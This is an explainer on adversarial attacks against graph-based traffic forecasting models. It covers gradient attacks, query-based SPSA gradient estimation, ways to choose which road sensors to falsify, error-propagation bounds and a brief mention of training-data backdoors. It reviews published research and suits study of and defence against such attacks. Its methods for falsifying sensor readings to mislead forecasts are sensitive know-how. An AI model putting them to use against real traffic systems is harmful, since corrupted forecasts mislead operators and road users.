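# Adversarial attacks on traffic forecasting models and the choice of sensors to perturb

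## What is a traffic forecasting model, and what counts as an attack on one?

A traffic forecasting model predicts how fast vehicles will move, or how many will pass, at points on a road network, usually up to an hour ahead. Navigation, signal control and congestion management depend on these predictions. The leading models are neural networks that process readings from hundreds of road sensors at once and pass information between neighbouring sensors. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the readings from a limited number of sensors, by a limited amount, to make the forecasts wrong. Most of the founding work on these attacks and on defences against them dates from 2021 to 2023. In July 2026, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) re-examined that work and disputed several of its conclusions, including the belief that training a model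 on attacked data makes it robust.

### From sensor readings to a forecast

California's freeway monitoring system, PeMS, samples each roadside station every 30 seconds. Researchers combine the samples into five-minute readings, so each station yields 288 a day. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yu, Yin and Zhu, 2017) used data in this form to build an early forecaster that treats the road network as a graph, in which each sensor is a node and edges join nearby sensors.

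"Near" usually means near by road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, gave the edge between sensors $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$W_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ if } \mathrm{dist}(i,j) \le \kappa, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the driving distance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the distances and $\kappa$ is a cut-off. Straight-line distance would mislead here. Two sensors on opposite sides of a highway can sit close together and record very different speeds, because a driver would have to go a long way to get from one to the other.

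Write $X_t$ for the readings of all $N$ sensors at time $t$. The forecaster $f_\theta$, with trained parameters $\theta$, takes the last 12 readings from every sensor (one hour) and returns the next 12:

$$(\hat{X}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{X}_{t+12}) = f_\theta(X_{t-11}, \dots, X_t;\, W).$$

For a network of 207 sensors, the model takes 2,484 numbers as input and outputs 2,484. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its forecasts as close as possible, on average, to what the sensors later recorded.

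### How the models mix time and space

Models of this kind are called spatiotemporal graph neural networks. They assume that a sensor's future readings depend on its own past readings and those of its neighbours, as *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) states. A jam on one road slows the roads that feed into it, so a drop in speed at one sensor is an early sign that speeds will drop at sensors upstream.

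The network handles the two kinds of dependence with two kinds of layer. A temporal layer runs along each sensor's own series and picks out trends. A graph layer then replaces each sensor's features with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours':

$$H^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{act}\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of all sensors at layer $l$, $\hat{A}$ is a normalised table of which sensors are connected (each sensor counts as its own neighbour), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, distinct from the road weights above, and $\mathrm{act}$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer carries information one step along the graph, so two layers carry it two steps. When Li and colleagues removed the graph part of their model, so that each sensor's forecast used only its own past, the error on held-out data rose sharply.

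Three model designs recur in the literature on attacks. STGCN, from Yu and colleagues, puts a graph layer between two convolutions over time and has no recurrent part. DCRNN, from Li and colleagues, models the spread of traffic as a random walk along the roads in both directions, and builds that step into a recurrent network that processes the hour's readings one at a time. Graph WaveNet, from Wu and colleagues, learns extra connections between sensors from the data, so one sensor can influence another even where the road map shows no link between them. It covers a long span of past readings with convolutions that skip over some of them, and it outputs the whole forecast at once.

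### Benchmarks and error measures

Nearly all the experiments use public recordings from California. METR-LA holds speeds, in miles per hour, from 207 loop detectors on Los Angeles County highways from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY holds 2017 speeds, in the same unit, from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. PeMS-D4 holds flow, in vehicles per five minutes, from 307 sensors. The papers differ on small details of the data. Li and colleagues describe PEMS-BAY as six months long but give dates that cover five. Wu and colleagues list 52,116 time steps, or 181 days, so six months looks right.

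The usual score is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between forecast and truth. Many papers add root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the gaps before averaging:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}.$$

$\Omega$ is the set of readings that sensors actually delivered. For the same total absolute error, RMSE is higher when the error is concentrated in a few forecasts, while MAE stays the same. If ten forecasts are each off by 2 mph, MAE and RMSE are both 2 mph. If nine are exact and the tenth is off by 20 mph, MAE is still 2 mph but RMSE is 6.3 mph.

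The models are fairly accurate on unaltered sensor readings. The table gives their MAE in miles per hour, as reported by Wu and colleagues. The first row is a baseline from Li and colleagues that ignores current traffic and averages the speeds at the same time and day of the week in previous weeks.

| Forecaster | METR-LA, 15 min ahead | METR-LA, 60 min ahead | PEMS-BAY, 15 min ahead | PEMS-BAY, 60 min ahead |
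|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| STGCN | 2.88 | 4.59 | 1.36 | 2.49 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.69 | 3.53 | 1.30 | 1.95 |

The baseline is useful for judging how serious an attack is. If false readings push a model's error on PEMS-BAY above about 2.9 mph, an operator would get better forecasts from last month's averages. On METR-LA, STGCN's hour-ahead forecasts are worse than the baseline even without an attack.

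An attack study compares the forecaster's error on true readings (the clean error) with its error on falsified readings (the attacked error). Clean errors do not always match between papers. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) reports a clean MAE of 6.35 for Graph WaveNet on METR-LA, far above the figure in the table. Its formula averages over all sensors without excluding missing readings, which may explain the gap. Percentage increases in error are therefore hard to compare between papers.

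Liu and colleagues also measured the attacked forecast's error against the true traffic ("global" error) and against the forecast the model would have made from clean readings ("local" error). Both errors are averaged over the whole network, so "local" in their tables does not refer to location.

### Adversarial examples when the output is a number

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the term for an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier, because the label either changes or it doesn't. A forecaster outputs numbers, and *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out that some change in the output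 is to be expected when the input changes. For example, if a sensor's reading drops from 60 mph to 40, a good forecaster should change its prediction.

No natural line separates a successful attack from a failed one. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes the lack of a formal definition and adopts a working one, in which the adversarial example is the input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true input that moves the output furthest. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) takes the same approach, maximising $\|f(x) - f(x+\delta)\|_2$ over changes $\delta$ of bounded size. Traffic studies mostly measure the distance from the truth instead of the distance from the clean output. The two measures can disagree, because a change that moves a forecast far from the clean output may bring it closer to the truth.

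To find a damaging change, an attacker with access to the model can follow the gradient, which tells how the forecast loss $L$ responds to a small change in each reading. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every input by the full amount allowed, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big),$$

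where $y$ is the true answer. They explained its power by simple addition. Suppose a model responds to each of $n$ inputs with a weight of average size $m$. Shift all the inputs by $\varepsilon$, each in its worst direction, and the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Random errors of the same size tend to cancel out. This is why a forecaster can shrug off ordinary sensor noise and still fail under attack. For PEMS-BAY, $n$ is 3,900 readings if the attacker controls every sensor but only 384 if the attacker controls 32 of them, so a great deal may hang on which 32 they are.

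FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The clip operation moves any reading more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value back to the limit. A single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ is the same as FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that attacks that use only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This evidence comes from image classifiers, but traffic researchers also adopted PGD as their standard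 method.

The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along that:

$$g^{k+1} = \mu\, g^{k} + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{k+1} = x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{k+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ controls how quickly the influence of past gradients fades, and $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted perturbations that would also work on models the attacker had never seen, but plain iteration tends to overfit to the model it runs on. In their tests on photographs, both versions always fooled the model they ran on, but on a second, unseen model the plain version succeeded in 22.8% of cases and the momentum version in 48.8%.

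### The attack problem on a road network

All of these methods change every input, which for a city means every sensor. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, considered that impractical and posed a different task: falsify readings at a small set of sensors so as to degrade the forecasts at all of them. Liu and colleagues gave the task its usual formal shape. At each moment $t$ the attacker picks a set $S_t$ of victim sensors and replaces the true readings $X$ with false ones $X'$ in order to solve

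$$\max_{S_t,\,X'} \; L\big(f_{\theta^*}(X'_{t-11}, \dots, X'_t;\, W),\; Y\big)$$

subject to

$$|S_t| \le \eta, \qquad |X'_{i} - X_{i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \in S_t, \qquad X'_{i} = X_{i} \text{ for } i \notin S_t.$$

$Y$ is the traffic that actually follows. The sensor budget $\eta$ limits the number of victim sensors, and the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any one reading. The parameters $\theta^*$ come from ordinary training on true data, and the attacker cannot change them.

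The graph $W$ also stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that an attacker cannot easily change which roads connect. Liu and colleagues treated the connections as part of the model, which suits forecasters like Graph WaveNet that learn some of the connections.

In image work, a small bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change invisible. Liu and colleagues describe their constraint as imperceptible to humans, but they scale speeds to run from 0 to 1 and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, so a victim sensor's reading can change by half the full range. Zhang rejects this type of bound as unsuited to sensors, arguing that a real attacker faces different kinds of limits.

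Once an attacker has chosen which sensors to perturb, PGD can easily compute the false readings. Choosing the sensors is a combinatorial search, and there are roughly $10^{44}$ ways to pick 32 sensors out of 325. That is too many to try, so every published attack uses some rule to rank sensors.

### When the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

Zhu and colleagues class attacks on traffic forecasters as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. Poisoning attacks come earlier and corrupt the training data. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that alters chosen stretches of a training series, so that any forecaster trained on it produces the attacker's forecast when a trigger pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise. An operator might catch this by inspecting the training data, but that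 inspection would not reveal an evasion attack, which leaves the training data unchanged.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model with all its parameters, the current readings and even the true future traffic. A grey-box attacker has the model and the readings but not the future traffic. A black-box attacker has the readings but cannot see inside the model, and must either query it and observe the outputs or train a substitute, called a surrogate model. Other papers define these levels differently. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use "white-box" to mean knowledge of the model and its training.

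The list includes future traffic because every formula above contains the true answer $y$, which someone attacking a traffic model cannot observe in time. An attacker can see what a picture shows before attacking an image classifier, but a traffic forecast issued at 8:00 covers the period from 8:05 to 9:00, and the attacker has to insert the false readings by 8:00, before that traffic exists.

With MAE as the loss, it is easy to see what the attacker lacks. For a single forecast $\hat{y}$, the gradient is

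$$\nabla_x |\hat{y} - y| = \mathrm{sign}(\hat{y} - y)\, \nabla_x \hat{y}.$$

The second factor depends only on the model and the readings, so a grey-box attacker can compute it. The first is a plus or minus sign that depends on whether the clean forecast is too high or too low, which the attacker can't know until the true reading arrives. If the attacker guesses the sign wrong, the attack first moves the forecast closer to the true value, but a strong attack may still push it well past that value. Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY is about 2 mph an hour ahead, so a 10 mph push in either direction will usually make the forecast worse. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) avoids the problem by using the model's own clean forecast in place of the true value, and attacks on traffic forecasters use a similar substitute, called the surrogate label.

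## Why do false readings at a few sensors change forecasts elsewhere?

Graph layers mix data from neighbouring sensors, so the forecast for an unattacked sensor depends partly on readings an attacker may have falsified at other sensors.

Removing the connections between sensors would stop false readings from changing forecasts elsewhere, but it would also make forecasts less accurate. When Wu and colleagues ran Graph WaveNet without these connections, its MAE (averaged over all 12 forecast steps) was 3.58 mph on METR-LA and 1.80 mph on PEMS-BAY. With all the connections, the errors fell to 3.04 and 1.58 mph. Errors are therefore 14 to 18% higher without the connections, even when there is no attack.

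### One false reading on a line of five sensors

In a simplified example, five sensors, A to E, lie along one road, each linked only to the sensors directly beside it. The true speed is 60 mph everywhere, and an attacker makes A report 30. Each graph layer simply replaces every sensor's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours'. The table shows the error at each sensor, in mph below the true speed.

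| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 layer | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 layers | 12.5 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 layers | 10.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| After 4 layers | 9.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The error spreads one sensor further with each layer, so it reaches E only at the fourth layer, and by then it is small. The victim sensor, A, still has the largest error.

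Even on this short road, the total error depends on which sensor gives the false reading. After two layers, the false reading at A has caused a total error of 24.2 mph. If the same false reading were at C instead, the total would be 33.3 mph, and at B it would be 34.2 mph. A false reading at B causes the most error because B is A's only neighbour and so supplies half of A's value.

The links between sensors determine which sensors an error can reach. In a real graph layer, the learned weights and the nonlinear function can also make the error grow, shrink or change sign as it spreads.

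Temporal layers do not move errors between sensors, but they do keep old readings in play. Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues (2025), in *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, proved a limit on how much one past reading can matter, for models that use convolutions over time. Take a reading at sensor $u$ from $i$ steps ago. Its influence on the current state of sensor $v$ is at most

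$$(\text{size of the model's weights}) \times (S^{m})_{uv} \times (R^{n})_{i0}.$$

Here $(S^m)_{uv}$ is a weighted count of the routes from $u$ to $v$ through $m$ graph layers, and $(R^n)_{i0}$ counts the routes from that past moment to the present through $n$ temporal layers. Distant sensors usually have few routes between them, so influence fades with distance. But in a deep stack of ordinary convolutions, the oldest readings have more routes to the output than the newest, so falsifying a reading from early in the hour may change the forecast more than falsifying the latest one. The proof does not cover recurrent models such as DCRNN.

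### How far an error can travel

Zhu and colleagues turned the hop-by-hop pattern into a proposition in 2021. Let $U$ hold the changes an attacker makes to the readings, and let $\phi_i$ be the squared change in the forecast for sensor $i$. For a graph convolutional model with $L$ layers,

$$\phi_i \le c\,\big\|(\hat{A}^{L})_{i\cdot}\,|U|\,\big\|_2^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the model's weights and $(\hat{A}^{L})_{i\cdot}$ is the row of $\hat{A}^L$ for sensor $i$. Each entry in that row is the combined weight of all $L$-step routes between $i$ and another sensor. If a sensor lies more than $L$ hops away, its entry is zero, and no false reading there can change the forecast at $i$, however large it is.

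Zhu and colleagues add that most such traffic models have three layers or fewer. When they attacked a single sensor in each of three forecasters, the damage fell mainly on that sensor and those one or two hops away. They concluded that an attacker who wants to degrade forecasts across the whole network has to spread the attacked sensors across it.

However, a single hop can cover a long distance along a freeway. The PEMS-BAY graph has 2,369 links for 325 sensors, or about seven per sensor, so one hop can skip several sensors.

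A false reading can also travel more hops along the road graph than a model has layers. Graph WaveNet has eight layers, and each can carry information two hops, for a total of up to 16. DCRNN repeats its graph step each time it takes in a new reading, so a false reading from the start of the hour can go through that step a dozen times.

Graph WaveNet's learned connections remove the hop limit altogether. Wu and colleagues compute them as

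$$\tilde{A}_{\mathrm{adp}} = \mathrm{SoftMax}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_1 E_2^{\top})\big).$$

Each sensor has ten learned numbers in table $E_1$ that describe it as a source of influence and ten in table $E_2$ that describe it as a target. Multiplying the tables gives a score for every pair of sensors, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which is meant to eliminate weak connections. But SoftMax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. Since $e^0 = 1$, a pair with a score of zero still gets a positive weight. If one score in a row of 325 is 5 and the others are all 0, the high-scoring connection gets 31% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.2%. Every sensor is then one hop from every other, so the proposition no longer rules anything out.

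A weight of 0.2% passes on very little error, so the damage depends mostly on the few large weights. Wu and colleagues found that these large weights were unevenly distributed among the sensors in METR-LA. One sensor, near the intersection of several main roads, strongly influenced most of the sensors they plotted, while another, on a single road, had much less influence. The first is presumably the better target.

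### Victims and neighbours on PEMS-BAY

In the opening example of their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the sensors on PEMS-BAY and changed their speed readings by less than 50%. In the morning peak, forecast accuracy fell by 60.4% at those sensors and by up to 47.23% at neighbouring ones.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues describe a rise in MAE from 1.975 to 6.1329 as a 67.8% degradation, so they divide the increase by the error under attack rather than the clean error. If they calculated the illustration's percentages the same way, errors rose to about 2.5 times their clean level at the victim sensors and 1.9 times at the worst-hit neighbours.

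The figure for neighbours is a maximum, so the effect on a typical neighbour was smaller. Ten percent is also a large share of the sensors to attack. With about seven links per sensor and the attacked sensors picked at random, roughly half of the others have at least one attacked sensor right next to them. The illustration is good evidence that errors spread from one sensor to the next, but weak evidence that a handful of sensors could spoil forecasts for a whole region.

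Zhang's experiments suggest that false readings affect forecasts elsewhere much less. The attacks targeted a connected corridor of five sensors, and the corridor's forecasts became badly wrong while the network-wide error barely changed. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the corridor's MAE rose from 1.9 to 6.1 mph, which alone would add only 0.065 mph to the average over all 325 sensors. Zhang stresses that a sensor's forecast is tied to its own reading, which fits the table above, where A has the largest error throughout. However, the attacks were designed to falsify the corridor's own forecast, so they do not show how much damage an attacker could do elsewhere by targeting other forecasts through the same five sensors.

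### A ceiling on the damage

Liu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the total damage. Let $Z$ be the output of an $L$-layer forecaster on true readings and $Z'$ its output on falsified ones. Then

$$\|Z - Z'\|_2^2 \le (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared changes in all the outputs. On the right, $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, $\beta$ is the largest factor by which the nonlinear function can stretch the difference between two inputs, and $C$ is the largest number of neighbours any sensor has. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ and the sensor budget $\eta$ limit the attacker.

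The proof goes one layer at a time. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in sensor $i$'s state before a layer, $\Delta_i^{+}$ for the change after it, and $e_{ij}$ for the weight of the link from $j$ to $i$, which is at most 1. Then

$$\|\Delta_i^{+}\|^2 \;\le\; \beta^2\Big\|\sum_{j \in N_i} e_{ij}\,\Delta_j W\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \beta^2\lambda^2 C \sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. The factor $C$ appears because the square of a sum of $C$ terms is at most $C$ times the sum of their squares. Now add up over all sensors. Each $\Delta_j$ occurs once for every neighbour of $j$, so at most $C$ times, which brings in a second factor of $C$. The total squared change therefore grows by at most $(\lambda\beta C)^2$ per layer. Before the first layer only the victims differ from the truth, and if each contributes at most $\varepsilon^2$, the total starts at no more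 than $\varepsilon^2\eta$.

That last step works only if $\varepsilon$ limits the change to a victim's whole hour of readings, taken together as one vector. In the attack, $\varepsilon$ limits each reading separately, so a victim with 12 readings can contribute $12\varepsilon^2$, and the right side of the bound needs an extra factor of 12.

The bound is loose. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$, $C = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\eta = 32$, the original formula gives $4^4 \times 0.25 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ for two layers and about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ for eight. But a PEMS-BAY forecast consists of 3,900 numbers (325 sensors times 12 steps). On a scale from 0 to 1, none of them can change by more than 1, so the total squared change cannot exceed 3,900. With the extra factor of 12, even the two-layer figure becomes 24,576, well above that limit.

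Four neighbours is also a low estimate. In Graph WaveNet, the main model that Liu and colleagues attacked, the learned connections make every sensor a neighbour of every other. That makes $C = 325$, and with only two layers the original formula gives about $9 \times 10^{10}$. The actual damage was far smaller. Their main attack on PEMS-BAY changed the hour-ahead forecasts by a root-mean-square 9.70 mph. If the speed scale runs from 0 to about 80 mph and forecasts for other times changed by a similar amount, the total squared change was around 57.

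The bound is loose mainly because it adds up the neighbours' errors at nearly their full size, while many graph layers average them. On the five-sensor road, with $C = 3$ (each sensor counts as its own neighbour), two layers and a 30 mph change at A, the bound on the total squared error is 72,900, while the actual total is 237.

The factor $C$ is unnecessary for the graph layer that Zhu and colleagues analyse. Their $\hat{A}$ divides each link's weight by the square root of the product of the link counts at its two ends, and multiplying by such a matrix never increases the total squared error. The ceiling therefore drops to $(\lambda\beta)^{2L}\varepsilon^2\eta$. For any number of layers, the ceiling in the example is 8, or 96 with the factor of 12.

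Graph WaveNet's learned connections lack this protection, because SoftMax makes the weights coming into each sensor add up to 1 but doesn't limit the weights going out. In the extreme case, if nearly all the incoming weight at all 325 sensors came from the same sensor, a single layer would copy that sensor's error to the entire network.

The theorem sets only an upper limit on how much the forecasts can change. This limit rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and to the square root of $\eta$, and exponentially with the number of layers, but the actual damage can be far smaller and need not follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the theorem to prove that robustness is related to the number of victims, the perturbation bound and the maximum degree $C$. The formula also gives the same value for any 32 sensors, whether they are at major junctions or at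 the edge of the map, so it cannot help an attacker choose between them. The limit from Zhu and colleagues is more useful for this because it includes the weight of the routes between each pair of sensors.

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the maximum degree with something closer to what the layers compute. For a graph convolutional network with weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$, they bound the probability that a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the inputs moves the output by more than $\sigma$. It is at most

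$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|_1\,\sum_{u}\hat{w}_u,$$

where $\hat{w}_u$ adds up the normalised weights of all walks of $L-1$ steps that start at sensor $u$. Dense graphs tend to have a larger sum, so Abbahaddou and colleagues expect false inputs to do more harm there.

Results on traffic data do not clearly confirm this. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, forecasts were more vulnerable in Hong Kong, where a road has two neighbours on average, than in Los Angeles, where a sensor has 14. But the attack was limited by the total number of neighbours of the perturbed sensors, and a limit of 50 allowed about 25 average roads in Hong Kong but only three or four average sensors in Los Angeles. Zhang found that attacks had amplified effects on the PeMS-D4 flow data and attributes this partly to sensors having fewer redundant neighbours. Extra links give a false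 reading more ways to spread, but they also give each sensor more true readings to dilute it. Which effect is stronger depends on the forecaster's learned weights.

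## How did the first methods search for the most damaging sensors?

In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, the attacker may falsify 10% of the sensors. On PEMS-BAY that means 32 out of 325, which gives $\binom{325}{32} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{44}$ possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets every second would need about $6 \times 10^{27}$ years to test them all. Each test is also slow, because measuring how much damage a set can do requires computing the worst false readings for its 32 sensors, which takes many runs of the forecaster.

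The most damaging set of sensors is hard to find because, in a real forecaster, the effect of one false reading can depend on the others. For example, two victim sensors close together may push down the same forecasts, and once those forecasts are near zero, the second victim adds little. An attacker therefore can't count on finding the best set by measuring the damage from each of the 325 sensors separately and taking the top 32. That method works on the five-sensor road described earlier, where the layers only average, so the errors from two false readings add up. Zhu and colleagues note that choosing the best set is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The early attacks used shortcuts that find a good set but don't guarantee that it is the best.

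### Rankings from the road map

The shortcuts that take the least computation need only the graph of links between sensors. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used three such shortcuts as baselines for their own methods.

A sensor's degree is the number of links it has. An attacker who picks the sensors with the highest degree assumes that false readings do the most harm at the sensors with the most direct neighbours.

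Betweenness centrality measures how often a sensor lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(i) = \sum_{j,k \neq i} \frac{\text{shortest routes from } j \text{ to } k \text{ through } i}{\text{shortest routes from } j \text{ to } k}.$$

It favours bridges and junctions that connect different parts of the city, on the assumption that errors travel long distances along the shortest routes.

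PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a sensor a high score if its neighbours have high scores and few other links:

$$\mathrm{PR}(i) = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{\mathrm{PR}(j)}{|N_j|}, \qquad \alpha = 0.85.$$

The score is the share of time a random walker would spend at sensor $i$ if, at each step, it followed a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumped to a random sensor. Zhu and colleagues print the formula with $|N_i|$ in place of $|N_j|$, which is presumably a misprint, because that version gives every sensor the same score, $1/N$.

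The table compares the three rules with the actual damage on the five-sensor road, where a false reading is 30 mph too low and the model has two averaging layers.

| Victim sensor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error caused (mph) | 24.2 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 24.2 |
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness (each pair counted once) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.135 |

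Degree gives B, C and D the same score. Betweenness ranks C first because it counts routes along the whole road, although an error travels at most two sensors in a two-layer model. PageRank gets the order right because its formula is almost the same as the formula for damage in an averaging layer. There, the damage a sensor can do is a sum over the sensors that use its value, where each contributes its own damage divided by the number of values it averages. PageRank is therefore a good guide to the extent that a forecaster behaves like plain averaging, but learned weights can make the forecaster behave quite differently.

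None of the three rules uses the forecaster's weights or the current traffic, so they pick the same sensors at midnight as in the morning peak. They do require the graph, however. Zhu and colleagues argue that an outsider will struggle to get it, because an operator may build it from the sensor layout, the road network or statistical relationships between sensors. Zhang considers the public road map good enough, and found that ranking sensors by degree rivalled ranking them by gradients.

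### The Spatially Focused Attack

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, avoided the combinatorial problem by attacking a single sensor. They only had to find the weakest sensor, so there were only as many candidates as sensors.

The attacker cannot observe future traffic, so the attack uses an "opposite state" in its place, which is congestion where traffic flows freely and free flow where it is congested. The attacker then looks for false readings that move the forecasts towards this state. Because the opposite state is far from what is likely to happen, a forecast close to it will be badly wrong, whether the clean forecast was slightly too high or too low.

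To compare sensors, the attack uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes designed to do damage in any traffic conditions, so the attacker does not have to compute new false readings for every moment in the data. A candidate sensor's weakness score is the number of sensors whose forecast error rises above a fixed threshold when the attacker applies the perturbation there. The score ignores how far each error exceeds the threshold, and it leaves out errors that fall just short.

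A genetic algorithm searches for the sensor with the highest score. It starts with a random group of candidates, keeps those that score best, and combines and alters them to produce new candidates. After the algorithm selects a sensor, the attack solves a final optimisation problem to find the false readings at that sensor that bring the forecasts closest to the opposite state.

To choose a single victim, the attacker could score every sensor in turn instead of using the genetic search. This takes only one trial per sensor and is certain to find the highest score. Because the universal perturbation does not depend on the current traffic, the attacker would need to do this only once, in advance.

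Full enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of attacked sensors grows, though. The 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY form 52,650 pairs and about 5.7 million sets of three. An attacker could still run a genetic search on sets of 32, but Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun designed theirs to choose a single sensor.

### The diffusion attack

Zhu and colleagues released their method, the diffusion attack, in April 2021. It handles many victims at once and assumes that the attacker can submit readings to the forecaster and see the forecasts, but cannot look inside it. They also gave each sensor its own cost $b_i$, since some are harder to tamper with than others. If $z_i$ is 1 for a victim sensor and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is the sensor's true readings and $u_i$ the changes to them, the task is

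$$\max_{U,\,z} \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i z_i \le B, \qquad -\varepsilon^{-} z_i x_i \le u_i \le \varepsilon^{+} z_i x_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the change in the forecast for sensor $i$, $w_i$ is the importance of that forecast, and $B$ is the total budget. If each perturbed sensor uses 1 unit of the budget, $B$ is the sensor budget $\eta$. The method compares the attacked forecast with the clean forecast, so it needs no information about future traffic. In the experiments, the goal was to create false congestion by lowering the predicted speeds.

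#### Estimating gradients from queries

Without access to the model, an attacker could estimate the gradient by nudging one reading at a time up and down and comparing the forecasts. For 207 sensors with 12 readings each, that takes 4,968 queries per step. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs only two. It nudges all the readings at once, each in a random direction $\Delta_j = \pm 1$, and then does the same with every direction reversed. Writing $\Phi$ for the weighted sum being maximised, the estimate for reading $j$ is

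$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{\Phi(U + c\Delta) - \Phi(U - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_j} \;\approx\; g_j + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the true gradient and $c$ is the size of the nudge. Each ratio $\Delta_k/\Delta_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the unwanted terms average out to zero over many steps.

A single estimate is very noisy. If all 2,484 readings have gradients of similar size, the noise is typically about 50 times as large as the gradient itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore used 30,000 steps, or about 60,000 queries, to compute the final false readings. To finish within the five minutes between readings, an attacker would need to make 200 queries a second.

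#### Choosing victims with a budget

To choose which sensors to attack, the method first runs SPSA for 100 steps with every sensor under attack and records how far each sensor's forecast moves, $\hat{\phi}_i$. It then treats the choice as a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the sensor with the highest value per unit of cost, $\hat{\phi}_i / b_i$, until the budget runs out. Finally, the long SPSA run computes false readings for the chosen sensors only.

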